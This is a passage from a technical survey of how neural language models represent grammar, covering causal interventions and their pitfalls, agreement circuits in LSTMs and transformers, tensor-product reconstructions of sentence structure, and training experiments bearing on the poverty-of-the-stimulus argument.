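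The study weakens one part of the traditional argument from islands. If acceptability varies gradually with the choice of words, an absolute ban on gaps in coordinated phrases does not correctly describe what speakers know. But the study does not show that people could learn the actual pattern without innate help. The models were trained on far more words than a child hears, and training experiments are needed to test whether networks can learn filler-gap dependencies from a child-sized amount of data.

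### Activations outside the normal range

All these conclusions assume that the altered network still works in roughly its usual way. But an intervention can produce activations that no real sentence would, and later layers may respond to them oddly. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) is about this problem.

The flipping experiments are the most vulnerable to this problem. With α = 5, Hao and Linzen's formula multiplies each number coordinate by −4. In the example with "The keys to the cabinet", this would move the coordinate from 3 to −12, far beyond the −2 of the singular version. Ravfogel and colleagues also enlarged their coordinates fourfold. Results obtained with such exaggerated values show that a direction can control the verb, but they may overstate how much it does so in ordinary sentences.

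Hao and Linzen checked for side effects. Applying their change to words other than nouns and verbs did not make BERT worse at predicting those words, whereas a change along random directions raised its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by a factor of about 53. This check is limited because words without grammatical number may have coordinates close to zero along the number directions, and multiplying those coordinates by −4 would hardly change them. The systematic reversal of the verb's number is better evidence, since an activation that the network could not use would be unlikely to produce it.

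Copying a value from another sentence avoids extreme coordinates, but it can still create combinations of activations that few real sentences would produce. After the swap in the example, the activation at "cabinet" indicates a singular subject while the one at "keys" still indicates a plural one.

### Subspace illusions

In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described a subtler problem, which they called an interpretability illusion. Swapping values along a direction can change the network's output even if the network does not normally use that direction for the property being tested.

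Suppose the first coordinate of an activation is 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, but no later layer reads it. The second coordinate is always 0 in ordinary sentences, but a negative value would make the network predict "rattles". The plural sentence then has the activation (1, 0) and the singular one (−1, 0). DAS could choose the diagonal direction a = (1, 1)/√2, for which the swap gives

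(1, 0) + (−√2)(1, 1)/√2 = (0, −1).

The second coordinate is now −1, and the network switches to "rattles". The experiment looks like a success, although neither coordinate normally carries the subject's number to the verb. The swap activated a dormant pathway using information from a place that the network ignores.

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, including everyone who wrote the original DAS paper, replied in 2024. They argued that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because it also covers explanations that everyone would consider good. A network may well spread a property over several components so that each one looks inactive or irrelevant on its own. They also attributed the examples that Makelov's group found in real models to how that group trained and evaluated DAS.

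The dispute is partly about what counts as an explanation, but researchers can also check a partial swap by comparing it with a swap of the whole activation. In the example, copying the whole activation from the singular sentence gives (−1, 0), which has no effect on the verb. A partial swap is suspect if it has an effect when the complete swap does not. The shared filler-gap mechanism does well on this test, because *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* found it by replacing whole activations.

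### Alignments that fit any algorithm

DAS normally restricts R to rotations, but the underlying theory doesn't require this. A network might encode grammar in a curved or otherwise complicated way, which would justify more flexible maps between activations and an algorithm's variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, some reversible map aligns any network perfectly with any algorithm. If the map is unrestricted, a perfect alignment is therefore no evidence that the network uses the algorithm.

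If different inputs produce different activations, and every possible output can be produced by some activation, an unrestricted map can identify the input from the activation, work out what the algorithm would output after a swap, and select an activation that yields that output. The map then performs the computation that the researcher wanted to attribute to the network.

Sutter and colleagues also showed this in practice. One of their tasks was to continue sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Using flexible maps, they aligned Pythia models that had random weights with an algorithm for this task and reached 100% accuracy. They could also align the smallest trained Pythia models, which cannot do the task.

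The theorem does not apply to the syntactic studies described here, which all used linear methods. In the filler-gap and island experiments, DAS could adjust only one direction at a time. But linear methods can also mislead. Geiger and colleagues had already tried DAS on networks with random weights. It failed on small networks, but when the hidden layer was far larger than the input, it found enough accidental structure to steer the output. Language models have large activation vectors, so tests on new sentences and controls such as reversed labels are still necessary.

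Restricting interventions to linear maps assumes that networks encode information linearly. If a linear intervention fails, the network may still use the property in a nonlinear form. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* and related work also raise the question of whether only one explanation fits a network, and Sutter and colleagues cite a result that several algorithms can align with the same network.

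This resembles the earlier dispute over probes, in which a powerful enough probe could learn the task itself. As with probes, it may help to ask how complicated the map has to be, and not only whether one exists. Sutter and colleagues found that as Pythia models trained, simpler maps became sufficient for a perfect alignment. Training evidently changed something that researchers could not have detected from accuracy alone, although they still have no agreed way to weigh a map's complexity against its accuracy.

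## Circuits and symbolic reconstructions of grammatical processing

Interventions can show that a network uses the number of "keys" to choose "rattle", and in roughly which layers. They reveal much less about how the network finds the subject, keeps its number separate from that of "cabinet" and makes it available for choosing the verb. In circuit analysis, researchers try to trace that computation through individual components, such as neurons and attention heads, and the connections between them.

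A circuit explains little if it accounts for only a small part of what the network does. Researchers can test whether a circuit is necessary by removing it and measuring how much worse the network performs. They can test whether it is sufficient by disabling everything else and measuring how much of the behaviour remains. Few studies of grammatical agreement report both tests.

### Number units in a recurrent network

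The first detailed agreement circuit came from an LSTM. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) set each of the 1,300 units to zero, one at a time, in the English network that Gulordava and colleagues had trained on Wikipedia. Only two units were consistently needed for difficult sentences: unit 776 for plural subjects and unit 988 for singular ones. The table gives the percentage of correct verbs, and a dash means a drop of less than 10 points.

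| Test sentences | Intact network | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The boys near the car greet…" | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| "The boys near the cars greet…" | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |
| "The boy near the cars greets…" | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| "The boy near the car greets…" | 99.2 | – | – |
| Natural sentences from Linzen and colleagues | 93.9 | 75.3 | – |

Each LSTM unit stores a value c, which it updates at every word:

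cₜ = fₜcₜ₋₁ + iₜuₜ.

Here u is a new candidate value, and the gates f and i are numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much of the old value to keep and how much of the new one to add. Suppose "keys" puts −0.9 into the plural unit. If f is 1 and i is 0 when the network reaches "cabinet", the stored value stays at −0.9, whatever the value of u. If f were 0 and i were 1, u would replace it.

Something therefore has to set the gates according to the structure of the sentence. To find it, Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear model to predict from the network's units how many phrases were still open at each word. One of the units with the most weight in that model, unit 1150, becomes active at the subject, stays active until the subject's verb and then drops sharply. It stays active even when the verb of a relative clause comes in between. Its connections to the number units are among the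 strongest those units receive. These connections push f towards 1 and i towards 0, so the number units keep what they have stored while unit 1150 is active.

This small mechanism is easy to follow and depends on something like the span between a subject and its verb, but it covers only part of the network's agreement behaviour. No single unit mattered when the subject and verb were adjacent or had only an adverb or two between them. Ten other units encode the number of the most recent noun, which is enough for easy sentences. Lakretz and colleagues also noticed that units 776 and 988 almost always encoded the correct number, even when the network chose the wrong verb. They suspect that the ten simpler units sometimes outweigh these two, in which case the error lies in how the network uses a correct state. They did not test whether the three-unit circuit could produce agreement without the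 rest of the network.

### The same mechanism in English and Spanish

A transformer doesn't need to carry the subject's grammatical number from word to word, because attention can retrieve it from an earlier position. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (Ferrando and Costa-jussà, 2024) traces how Google's Gemma 2B does this in sentences that begin like "The executive that embarrassed…" and continue with "has" or "have".

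Their analysis relies on a convenient property of transformers. Each attention head and each feed-forward block (the part of a layer that processes one position at a time) adds a vector to a running total, and the network multiplies the final total by a matrix U to get a score for every possible next token. If a component adds the vector v, its direct contribution to the preference for "has" over "have" is therefore

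v · U(has) − v · U(have),

where U(has) is the column of the matrix for "has". Ferrando and Costa-jussà combined this measure with activation patching, which also captures a component's indirect effects through later layers. The circuit has four main steps:

1. In the early layers, the activation at the subject noun carries its number.
2. By the middle layers, some of this information has spread to "that" and to the verb of the relative clause.
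3. In layer 13, one attention head brings it to the last position. The head adds roughly the same direction each time, with opposite signs for singular and plural subjects.
4. A few neurons in that layer and the next several respond to the direction. The most important one, neuron 2069 in layer 13, raises the scores of "are" and "were" when its value is positive and of "is", "has" and "was" when it is negative.

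The Spanish circuit uses the same head in layer 13 as the English one, and many of the same neurons. Layer 17 contributes more in Spanish, partly through a neuron that is active only after plural subjects and promotes plural verbs in several languages other than English. To test whether the two languages share a code for number, Ferrando and Costa-jussà found the direction for number using English sentences and added it to the head's output in Spanish ones. This switched the prediction from singular to plural, and subtracting the direction had the opposite effect. In one example, "son" and "eran" replaced "era", "es" and "fue" (all singular forms of "to be") among the ten most likely tokens, while most of the other tokens stayed.

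Gemma 7B and Gemma 2 2B each have a head with a similar role, although in Gemma 2 2B the English direction fully reversed only the plural Spanish sentences. Even in Gemma 2B, the negative side of neuron 2069 promotes singular verbs in English but also a few plural ones in other languages, such as the Italian "sembrano".

Ferrando and Costa-jussà report how the scores of the two verbs change, but not how much of Gemma's agreement behaviour the circuit explains. The study also provides more evidence about how the model passes the subject's number to the verb than about how it finds the subject. The subject is the first noun in this kind of sentence, so a network that passed on the first noun's number would do just as well. English and Spanish are fairly similar languages. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) extends the comparison to five model families and to 24 languages with overt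 agreement in the forms tested, plus some with little or none. It discards examples in which the model produces the wrong form, so its circuits describe only successful agreement.

### Circuits made of features

An attention head or neuron can serve several functions, which makes a circuit built from them hard to interpret. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) instead built circuits from sparse autoencoder features in Pythia-70M, a very small language model. The autoencoders do not reconstruct the activations perfectly, so the circuits also include "error nodes" for what the features miss.

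To find the features that matter, Marks and colleagues compare two inputs, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". Let m be the difference between the log probabilities of "are" and "is". The effect of a feature a is the change in m when a takes its value from the second input and everything else starts from the first. Measuring this separately for every feature would take far too long, so they estimate it as

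(slope of m with respect to a) × (a₂ − a₁),

where a₁ and a₂ are the feature's values for the two inputs. If m rises by 0.5 for each unit of a feature, and the feature is 3 units stronger after "teachers", its estimated effect is 1.5. The relation is not really a straight line, so Marks and colleagues combine slopes taken at ten points between the two values. They keep the features and connections whose effects exceed a threshold.

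They then measure sufficiency directly. They fix everything outside the circuit at its average value and compute the circuit's faithfulness,

(m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole network) − m(nothing)),

where m(nothing) is the result with every component at its average. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the network. They exclude the first layers from this test, since components there mostly respond to specific words, which differ between the sentences used to find the circuit and those used to test it.

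Fewer than 100 nodes explained most of Pythia-70M's agreement behaviour, while explaining half of it took about 1,500 neurons. Removing a few nodes eliminated the behaviour. But some of the nodes are error nodes, each of which represents a whole vector of unexplained activity. Performance collapsed without the error nodes in the residual stream, the model's running total of layer outputs, so part of the behaviour remains unexplained.

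The comparison with neurons also depends on the definition of a neuron. Marks and colleagues count every coordinate of an activation, not only the feed-forward neurons that Arora and colleagues found to be as sparse as features.

Marks and colleagues labelled by hand every node in a circuit for agreement across a relative clause, as in "The athlete that the managers like does…". To do this, they raised the threshold until only 86 nodes remained. The resulting circuit is the best-documented feature circuit for grammar, but its faithfulness is 0.21, meaning it explains about a fifth of the behaviour. If the whole network preferred the right verb by 4 units and the averaged network had no preference, these nodes would produce a preference of 0.84.

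The part of the mechanism that the circuit explains resembles the LSTM's. Some features detect the subject's number and directly promote matching verbs. Others detect the boundary of a relative clause or prepositional phrase and help move the subject's number to the end of it. The circuit overlaps heavily with the one for "The secretaries near the cars have…", and less with the one for simple sentences. Two very different architectures therefore both learned a separate route for agreement across an intervening phrase, and in both the route depends on where the phrase ends.

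### Units shared by different kinds of agreement

English verbs agree with their subjects, "this" and "these" agree with the nouns they introduce, and "himself" and "themselves" agree with their antecedents. A grammar can treat all three as instances of one relation. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) investigated whether language models do too. They used a method from neuroscience that locates brain regions by comparing responses to two kinds of stimulus. For each of BLiMP's 67 contrasts, they selected the 1% of units (individual coordinates of an activation) whose activity differed most between the acceptable and unacceptable sentences. They tested seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters.

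Between 63% and 95% of the selected units reappeared when the researchers used different sentences of the same type. Across the three kinds of agreement, the sets overlapped by 15% to 23% on average. They overlapped with the sets for other grammatical contrasts by 6% to 8%, compared with about 1% expected by chance. No unit belonged to all 67 sets. Kryvosheieva and colleagues conclude that agreement is a real category for these models and that there is no general-purpose syntax unit.

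The first conclusion needs some caution. A control experiment replaced nouns or verbs with others that changed the meaning but kept the sentence grammatical. The units that responded to this change overlapped with the agreement units by 13%, only slightly less than the lower figure for two kinds of agreement. Some of the shared units may simply respond to one word replacing another. The second conclusion also needs caution, because units may be too small to reveal what constructions share. Amplifying three attention heads in Pythia improved performance on several BLiMP categories, so different constructions can depend on the same head even if they use different coordinates of its output.

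Setting the selected units to zero lowered accuracy on the corresponding contrast by an average of 7.6 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for random units. The drop varied widely between models, from 20.9 points in Gemma 3 to 0.8 in DeepSeek's model, where the effects were inconsistent. Most of the models therefore retained most of the behaviour without these units. The ablations tested each contrast separately, so they do not establish whether the *shared* units cause several kinds of agreement. Kryvosheieva and colleagues describe their evidence on that question as mainly correlational.

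They found the same tendency in Russian and Chinese, using Gemma 3. Agreement units also overlapped between languages, by 10% for English and Russian and 2% for English and Chinese. Across 57 languages, those with more similar syntax shared more of the units for subject-verb agreement. This could be partly because closely related languages also share many words and endings.

### Binding words to roles

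All these circuits handle a single property with two values, but understanding a sentence takes more than that. A network that represents "plural", "singular", "key" and "cabinet" must also encode that "plural" goes with "key". Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) start from it in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, asking how a vector can encode both which words a sentence contains and how they are arranged.

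Adding up word vectors is not enough. Suppose that the vector for "cats" is (1, 2), for "chase" (3, 1) and for "dogs" (2, 5). The sum for "cats chase dogs" is (6, 8), and so is the sum for "dogs chase cats". A tensor product representation, which Paul Smolensky, one of the paper's authors, proposed in the late 1980s, avoids this by pairing each word, called a filler, with a vector for its role. The whole encoding is

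W(Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b,

where fᵢ is the vector for a word and rᵢ the vector for its role. The tensor product ⊗ multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other and arranges the results in a grid.

In the simplest case, the vectors for the subject, verb and object roles are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The product of "cats" and the subject role is a grid with two rows and three columns, with (1, 2) in the first column and zeros elsewhere. Adding the grids for all three words gives the following columns.

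| Sentence | Subject column | Verb column | Object column |
|---|---|---|---|
| cats chase dogs | (1, 2) | (3, 1) | (2, 5) |
| dogs chase cats | (2, 5) | (3, 1) | (1, 2) |

The two sentences now have different encodings, and the first column of each grid gives the subject. W and b then turn the grid into a vector of whatever length the network uses. The result may look like an arbitrary list of numbers, because W can mix all six numbers in the grid and the role vectors can be more complicated than these. A linear calculation can still recover each word, as long as the role vectors are linearly independent and W loses no information.

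The formula is restrictive. Whatever the values of f, r, W and b, the encodings have to satisfy equations such as

E(cats chase dogs) − E(cats chase mice) + E(birds chase mice) = E(birds chase dogs),

where E is the encoding of a sentence. An arbitrary network has no reason to obey them. This matters because, as Sutter and colleagues proved, a sufficiently flexible map can align any network with any algorithm.

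### Replacing activations with the formula

In the test, a researcher first assigns each word a role. A program then adjusts f, r, W and b until the formula's output is as close as possible to the network's own activations. Finally, the researcher replaces those activations with the formula's output and runs the rest of the network. The score is the share of new inputs for which the network still produces a completely correct answer.

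McCoy and colleagues began with small networks that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of up to six letters. They trained four architectures, including a recurrent network and a transformer, ten times on each task. When a letter's role was its position counted from both ends of the list, the average score was above 99% for every combination of architecture and task except one, which scored 97.3%. How well other roles worked depended on the task. For recurrent networks that reverse lists, counting only from the right did nearly as well, but counting only from the left gave a poor match. Defining each role by the neighbouring letters always did worse than counting from both ends, even though it allowed 729 roles instead of 21. Giving every letter the same role, which discards their order, failed on all three tasks but worked fairly well for networks trained to put letters in alphabetical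 order, where the original order is irrelevant.

They then studied seven language models with about 1.5 to 27 billion parameters, including GPT-2 XL, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3. They examined the activation at the full stop, because a left-to-right model has processed the whole sentence by that point. They trained a separate decoder to reconstruct the sentence from this activation, then gave it the formula's output instead. The decoder perfectly reconstructed every sentence like "The spy helped the poet" from either input.

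For sentences with more varied structures, the formula worked well when a word's role was its position in the string, but substantially worse when it was the word's position in the dependency tree. Retraining the decoder to output a syntax tree didn't change this. At the full stop, the models seem to store mainly the order of the words rather than a syntax tree. This is compatible with the probing results, because probes find the most syntax at other words.

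These results concern what a new decoder can extract, not what the language model uses. For that, McCoy and colleagues studied GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI with about 20 billion parameters, on six tasks. Three of the tasks were grammatical:

- turning an active sentence into a passive one
- changing the past tense to the present, which requires finding each verb's subject
- turning a statement into a yes-no question

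The last of these is Chomsky's old example. Given "The professor who the painter will encourage would visit the musician", the model has to move "would" rather than "will".

This time the formula replaced the activations in every layer, at every position that varied between inputs. McCoy and colleagues assumed that each activation encodes its own word and all the earlier ones. In "The spy helped the poet", the activation at "helped" would contain "spy" in a role that means roughly "subject noun, as recorded at the verb". With roles like this one, GPT-OSS did almost as well as with its own activations, and its largest loss was 2.4 percentage points, in arithmetic. Roles based on word order were only slightly worse on the three grammatical tasks, so this test alone gives little reason to prefer syntactic roles.

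### Moving an adjective

The formula treats an encoding as a sum of separate parts, so it predicts that one could change a single part and leave the others alone. Take "The economists stopped the polite tourists". To move "polite" to the subject, McCoy and colleagues change the activation E to

E − W(f_polite ⊗ r_object adjective) + W(f_polite ⊗ r_subject adjective).

When GPT-OSS then put the sentence into the present tense, it behaved as if the input had been "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Such edits to adjectives worked 98% of the time, and moving a prepositional phrase worked 89% of the time. Moving a relative clause worked 96% of the time, even though a verb inside the clause had to change from singular to plural to match its new noun. Across 31 kinds of edit, including some in arithmetic, logic and code, the average success rate was 90%.

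Moving an adjective also changes its place in the string. To separate the two, McCoy and colleagues compared sentences like these:

- "The dancer behind the **popular** tutor recognizes the librarian."
- "The dancer recognizes the **popular** tutor behind the librarian."

In both sentences, they moved "popular" from the fifth word to the eighth, so that it described the librarian. The two edits change word order identically, but in the first sentence the adjective leaves a phrase attached to the subject, and in the second it enters a phrase attached to the object. If the edits changed only word order, each should also work on the other's sentence, but each worked every time on its own sentence and never on the other. This is much better evidence for syntactic roles than the small difference in replacement scores.

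The separation was less complete for relative clauses. When the adjective moved backwards in the present-tense task, edits meant for the other sentence still worked 39% of the time in one direction and 61% in the other. GPT-OSS's code for position may therefore mix syntactic structure with word order.

Structure is also spread across more word positions than word identity is. The researchers could usually replace one word with another by editing only the activation at that word. To give a word a new role, they also had to edit the activations at later words, and accuracy fell substantially when they did not.

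### Word-role pairs the formula has not seen

A network could pass most of these tests without composing anything. It might have one vector for "cats as subject" and an unrelated one for "cats as object", which would distinguish the two sentences about cats and dogs without any general notion of a subject. With enough dimensions, the formula can fit this kind of code by memorising each pair. McCoy and colleagues showed this with an artificial network that assigned a random vector to every pair. The formula matched the network well on pairs from the training data but failed completely on new ones.

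They therefore withheld certain pairs while fitting the formula to the real networks. For example, the fitting data might include activations for "scientist" in other roles and for other nouns as subjects, but never for "scientist" as subject. If the network builds its code from separate parts, the formula can predict the missing combination. Otherwise, n unfamiliar words can only be assigned to the n remaining positions at random, which is right once in n! attempts, or one in 24 for four words. The formula did substantially better than chance for all seven language models, apart from the first layer in some cases, and for GPT-OSS on every task except arithmetic.

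McCoy and colleagues added a penalty that makes the formula use as few dimensions as possible for words and roles. When tested on three of the models with five unfamiliar pairs at a time, the formula scored zero without the penalty and between 86% and 90% with it. The penalty cannot create regularities that the activations lack, but the zero score without it shows how easily the formula can fit well by memorising pairs.

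### Nearly symbolic, or only describable in symbols

McCoy and colleagues limit their claims in several ways. The experimenter supplies the roles, so the method tests a hypothesis about structure rather than discovering one. Success also doesn't show that the hypothesis is the simplest that would work. A formula that uses positions counted from both ends of a list can match a network that uses only positions counted from the left, because the extra information can go unused. Several other schemes for binding words to roles are special cases of the same formula, and the method cannot tell them apart. Finally, the formula describes finished activations, not how the network produces them, and nobody claims that a transformer calculates tensor products.

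The formula reproduces nearly all of GPT-OSS's performance on the chosen tasks but does not show how the model achieves it. The agreement circuits do describe a mechanism, but one that accounts for a modest or unmeasured share of behaviour.

The results bear on an old dispute about symbols and neural networks. The paper distinguishes three positions. Eliminativists regard symbolic theories as rough and sometimes misleading summaries of what networks do. Implementationalists, such as Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, hold that a network can behave like a symbol system only by containing one. McCoy and colleagues favour a middle position, limitivism, which holds that networks approach symbol systems but never quite become them.

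McCoy and colleagues infer that the activations contain a noisy version of a symbolic structure and that the formula gives the clean version. One of their arguments is that the edits work only 90% of the time, but a failed edit could also mean that the researchers chose slightly wrong roles or that the formula fitted the activations imperfectly. Their more interesting argument is that, at full stops, the decoder reconstructed 71% of the complex sentences from GPT-OSS's own middle-layer activations and 96% from the formula's output, although it had never trained on the formula. But the "noise" may be useful, because an activation at a full stop also has to help predict the next sentence, and the formula leaves out everything except words and their positions.

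An eliminativist can object that success on these tasks may reveal little about how a network handles ordinary language, where meaning and frequency matter too. A short program could carry out all six tasks perfectly, and the alphabetical-order experiment shows that networks rely less on order when a task doesn't need it. The filler-gap experiments support this objection, since a direction learned from questions about people transferred poorly to questions about things. Still, a summary that predicts the effect of moving an adjective, and can be extended to unseen combinations of word and role, is more than a rough one, and a strict eliminativist has to explain why it works so well.

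Implementationalism has a different difficulty. Fodor and Pylyshyn valued symbols because they explain why anyone who understands "the dog saw the hedgehog" also understands "the hedgehog saw the dog". Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen found in 2020 that networks trained on "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it appeared as an object. The formula's success on unseen pairs need not contradict this, because McCoy and colleagues withheld those pairs only from the formula. GPT-OSS itself had presumably been trained on many sentences with "scientist" as the subject. Together, the two results suggest that training may give a network a systematic code for the combinations in its training data without ensuring that the code extends to others. Checking this would require controlling the network's own training data.

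## Training experiments on what has to be built in

Probes, interventions and circuit analysis describe a network after training. They can show that a network tracks the subject of a sentence, but not whether this ability came from the training text or from a design that made it likely. To separate the two, researchers train networks with different texts or designs and test which grammatical rules they learn.

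### Measuring a head start

Every learner has an inductive bias, so what matters is how strongly the bias favours the right grammar. Warstadt and Bowman (2022), in *What Artificial Neural Networks Can Tell Us About Human Language Acquisition*, propose a measure of this. Let e be a learning environment, meaning a body of language that a learner might encounter, and let L(e) be the grammar that learner L settles on there. Let H* be the set of grammars that a typical native speaker might have. The learner's innate advantage is then

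A(L, H*) = Σ P(e), summed over every e for which L(e) is in H*.

A learner's advantage is the probability that it ends up with an acceptable grammar in a typical environment. Suppose that 10% of children hear questions like "Is the man who is tall in the room?" and the rest never do. A learner that adopts the structural rule only after hearing such a question has an advantage of 0.1. One that prefers the structural rule from the start has an advantage of 1, and one that sticks to the word-order rule whatever it hears has an advantage of 0. Nobody can calculate this for people, and calculating it for a network would mean training it repeatedly in different environments. Still, the definition shows that two learners' biases can be compared only across the same range of environments.

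Warstadt and Bowman propose ablation experiments. The researcher picks something that supposedly makes a piece of grammar learnable, such as a certain kind of sentence or a preference for hierarchical rules, and trains a network without it. If the network learns the grammar anyway, it did not need what was removed. The conclusion extends to people only if the network had no advantage over them that could have made up for the loss.

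Failure is harder to interpret, because a network may fail for lack of something other than an innate bias. Children see what people are talking about, hear intonation and take part in conversations, and the network may have needed any of these. Showing that people require an innate bias would take a network that fails despite having every other advantage people have, and nobody can build such a network. The method is therefore more useful to critics of nativism than to its defenders. Even a success shows only that people *could* learn something without innate help. They might still be born knowing it, since starting with useful knowledge is an advantage over having to acquire it.

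Most well-known models fail the condition about other advantages because they train on far more words than a child hears. Warstadt and Bowman estimate that a child hears between tens of millions and a hundred million words before puberty, whereas GPT-3 trained on about 200 billion. RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, came within two percentage points of human accuracy in six of BLiMP's 12 categories after training on 30 billion words, but Zhang and colleagues found that versions trained on 100 million words did so in two at most. Written text is also easier to learn from than sound. In 2022, the best model trained on audio scored 58% on a spoken version of BLiMP, while RoBERTa models trained on 100 million words of text scored over 79% on the written one.

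The network can still have general-purpose biases like those Tomasello attributes to children, provided they are no stronger than humans'.

### Examples that fit two rules

One way to expose a network's bias is to train it on examples that fit two rules equally well, then test it on a sentence where the rules give different results. *What can linguistics and deep learning contribute to each other?* (2018) illustrates this with a network that learns to turn "My walrus can giggle" into "Can my walrus giggle?" and is then given "My walrus that will eat can giggle". If it moves "can" to the front, it has learned the structural rule, which moves the main clause's auxiliary. If it moves "will", it has learned the word-order rule, which moves the first auxiliary.

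McCoy, Frank and Linzen ran a large experiment of this kind in 2020, using networks that convert one sentence into another. Seemingly minor details of a network's design affected which rule it followed. The only feature that consistently led to the structural rule was a tree-shaped architecture, in which the network combines words by following a parse tree. The researchers supplied the tree, so the experiment didn't show that a network could discover hierarchy on its own.

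Their training sentences were artificial, and real speech might contain indirect clues to the right rule. So in 2023, Yedetore and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers on 9.6 million words from CHILDES, a collection of transcribed conversations with children. Both kinds of network still formed questions that fitted the word-order rule better than the right one. But Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Large Language Models and the Argument From the Poverty of the Stimulus*, equate this corpus with only about ten months of a child's experience. The children who passed the classic test of question formation were several years old.

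Later work found that the training task matters as much as the architecture. Ahuja and colleagues trained transformers on different tasks, using several artificial datasets. Transformers trained to convert one sentence into another often failed to learn the structural rule, whereas those trained to predict the next word consistently learned it. Ahuja and colleagues connect this to simplicity, because the transformers tended to generalise hierarchically when a hierarchical grammar was the most compact description of the training sentences. A network that predicts every word must account for the whole sentence, including its relative clauses, and a grammar with reusable phrases does this more compactly than a list of word sequences. Other researchers got networks to learn the structural rule by training them for much longer or by adding information about meaning.

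These results undercut Chomsky's premise that a learner without a language faculty would find the word-order rule simpler than the structural one. The word-order rule may well be simpler for a learner that only has to move an auxiliary, but a learner that has to model whole sentences already benefits from representing phrases, so the structural rule adds little complexity. However, most of the positive results come from artificial languages with small vocabularies, so they do not establish that ordinary speech contains enough evidence to learn the structural rule.

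### Removing the direct evidence

Another approach starts from natural text and deletes the sentences that supposedly teach a rule. Misra and Mahowald (2024) studied the odd English pattern in "a beautiful five days", where "a" precedes a plural noun. They removed every example of the pattern from a corpus with about as many words as a child hears, then trained transformers on the rest. The models still learned the pattern better than scrambled versions such as "a five beautiful days", probably from related and much more common phrases such as "a few days". Dupre's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supplement, *Innateness and (Large) Language Models*, treats this as a good example of how deleting training sentences can answer a claim that learners need a particular kind of sentence. No theory of universal grammar depends on this pattern, though, so the study is more useful as a demonstration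 of the method than as an argument against nativism.

Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, applied the method to four phenomena that nativists do rely on:

- yes-no questions, as in the walrus example
- islands, including clauses that begin with "whether" or "after"
- binding, as in "The boy said the girl likes herself"
- "wanna", which can replace "want to" in "When do you wanna laugh?" but not in "Who do you wanna laugh?"

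About three-quarters of their training text was transcribed speech, and the rest was simple stories and encyclopedia articles. They removed every sentence that directly supported a correct rule over its rival, then trained transformers and a 5-gram model. The table shows how often each model preferred the grammatical sentence in a minimal pair, where guessing would give 50%.

| Phenomenon | Transformer, 10 million words | Transformer, 50 million words | 5-gram, 10 million words | 5-gram, 50 million words |
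|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islands | 68.2 | 72.2 | 58.3 | 61.4 |
| Yes-no questions | 55.7 | 53.8 | 60.7 | 56.9 |
| Binding | 52.8 | 65.1 | 45.3 | 43.1 |
| "Wanna" | 77.7 | 84.9 | 77.4 | 74.6 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that transformers can extract hierarchical regularities from indirect evidence alone. The results for islands and binding support this, since the transformer clearly beat the 5-gram model and improved with more text. The result for yes-no questions does not support it, because the transformer scored barely above chance and the 5-gram model, which cannot represent a main clause, did better at both corpus sizes. Even with 100 million words and nothing removed, the transformer scored only 51.9%. GPT-2, which has the same architecture but was trained on 40 gigabytes of text, reached 78.7%, so the architecture can learn more than it did from these corpora.

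The scores for "wanna" are also hard to interpret. The two models scored equally when trained on 10 million words, and both could have succeeded by learning that "laugh" goes better with "when" than with "who".

Putting the deleted sentences back had no consistent effect. At 50 million words, the transformer averaged 66.9% with them and 69.0% without. This is not very surprising, since questions that decide between the two rules made up only about 0.2% of the sentences. The networks learned whatever they did mostly from other sentences, which suggests that the old argument over how often children hear such questions was partly irrelevant.

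Children seem to learn more from their input than the transformer does. In earlier studies that Yang and colleagues collected, children's accuracy on binding rose from 57.5% at around age four to 89.4% at six, and their accuracy on yes-no questions rose from 38% to 80% between the ages of three and five. The transformer reached only 73.1% on binding with 100 million words. These percentages are not directly comparable, because the children had to produce sentences or act them out, while the transformer chose between two sentences. But the difference in tasks probably doesn't explain why the transformer didn't improve at all on yes-no questions.

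### Fillers and gaps on a child's budget

Much of the recent work on child-sized data grew out of the BabyLM challenge, a yearly competition to train the best language model on 10 or 100 million words. Entrants may change the architecture, the kind of text and the order in which the model reads it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supplement, the results so far encourage both empiricists and nativists. Models can clearly acquire some grammatical abilities without the trillions of tokens used to train commercial models, but models trained on this little text still have gaps.

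The dispute has been sharpest over filler-gap dependencies. In 2023, Wilcox, Futrell and Levy reported that language models learn both the link between "who" and a later gap and the islands that block it. They argued that this undermines the case for innate knowledge. Lan and colleagues replied with two constructions in which an extra gap rescues a sentence:

- "I know who John's talking to is going to annoy soon" (a parasitic gap)
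- "I know who John met recently and is going to annoy soon" (across-the-board movement)

Each becomes ungrammatical if "you" fills the second gap, as in "is going to annoy you soon". Lan and colleagues compared the surprisal S of "you" with that of "soon" after "annoy",

Δ = S(you) − S(soon),

and counted an item as correct if Δ was positive. Most models failed badly. GPT-3 got 40.9% of the parasitic gaps and 71.6% of the across-the-board sentences right, but no other model exceeded 18.1% and 30.1%.

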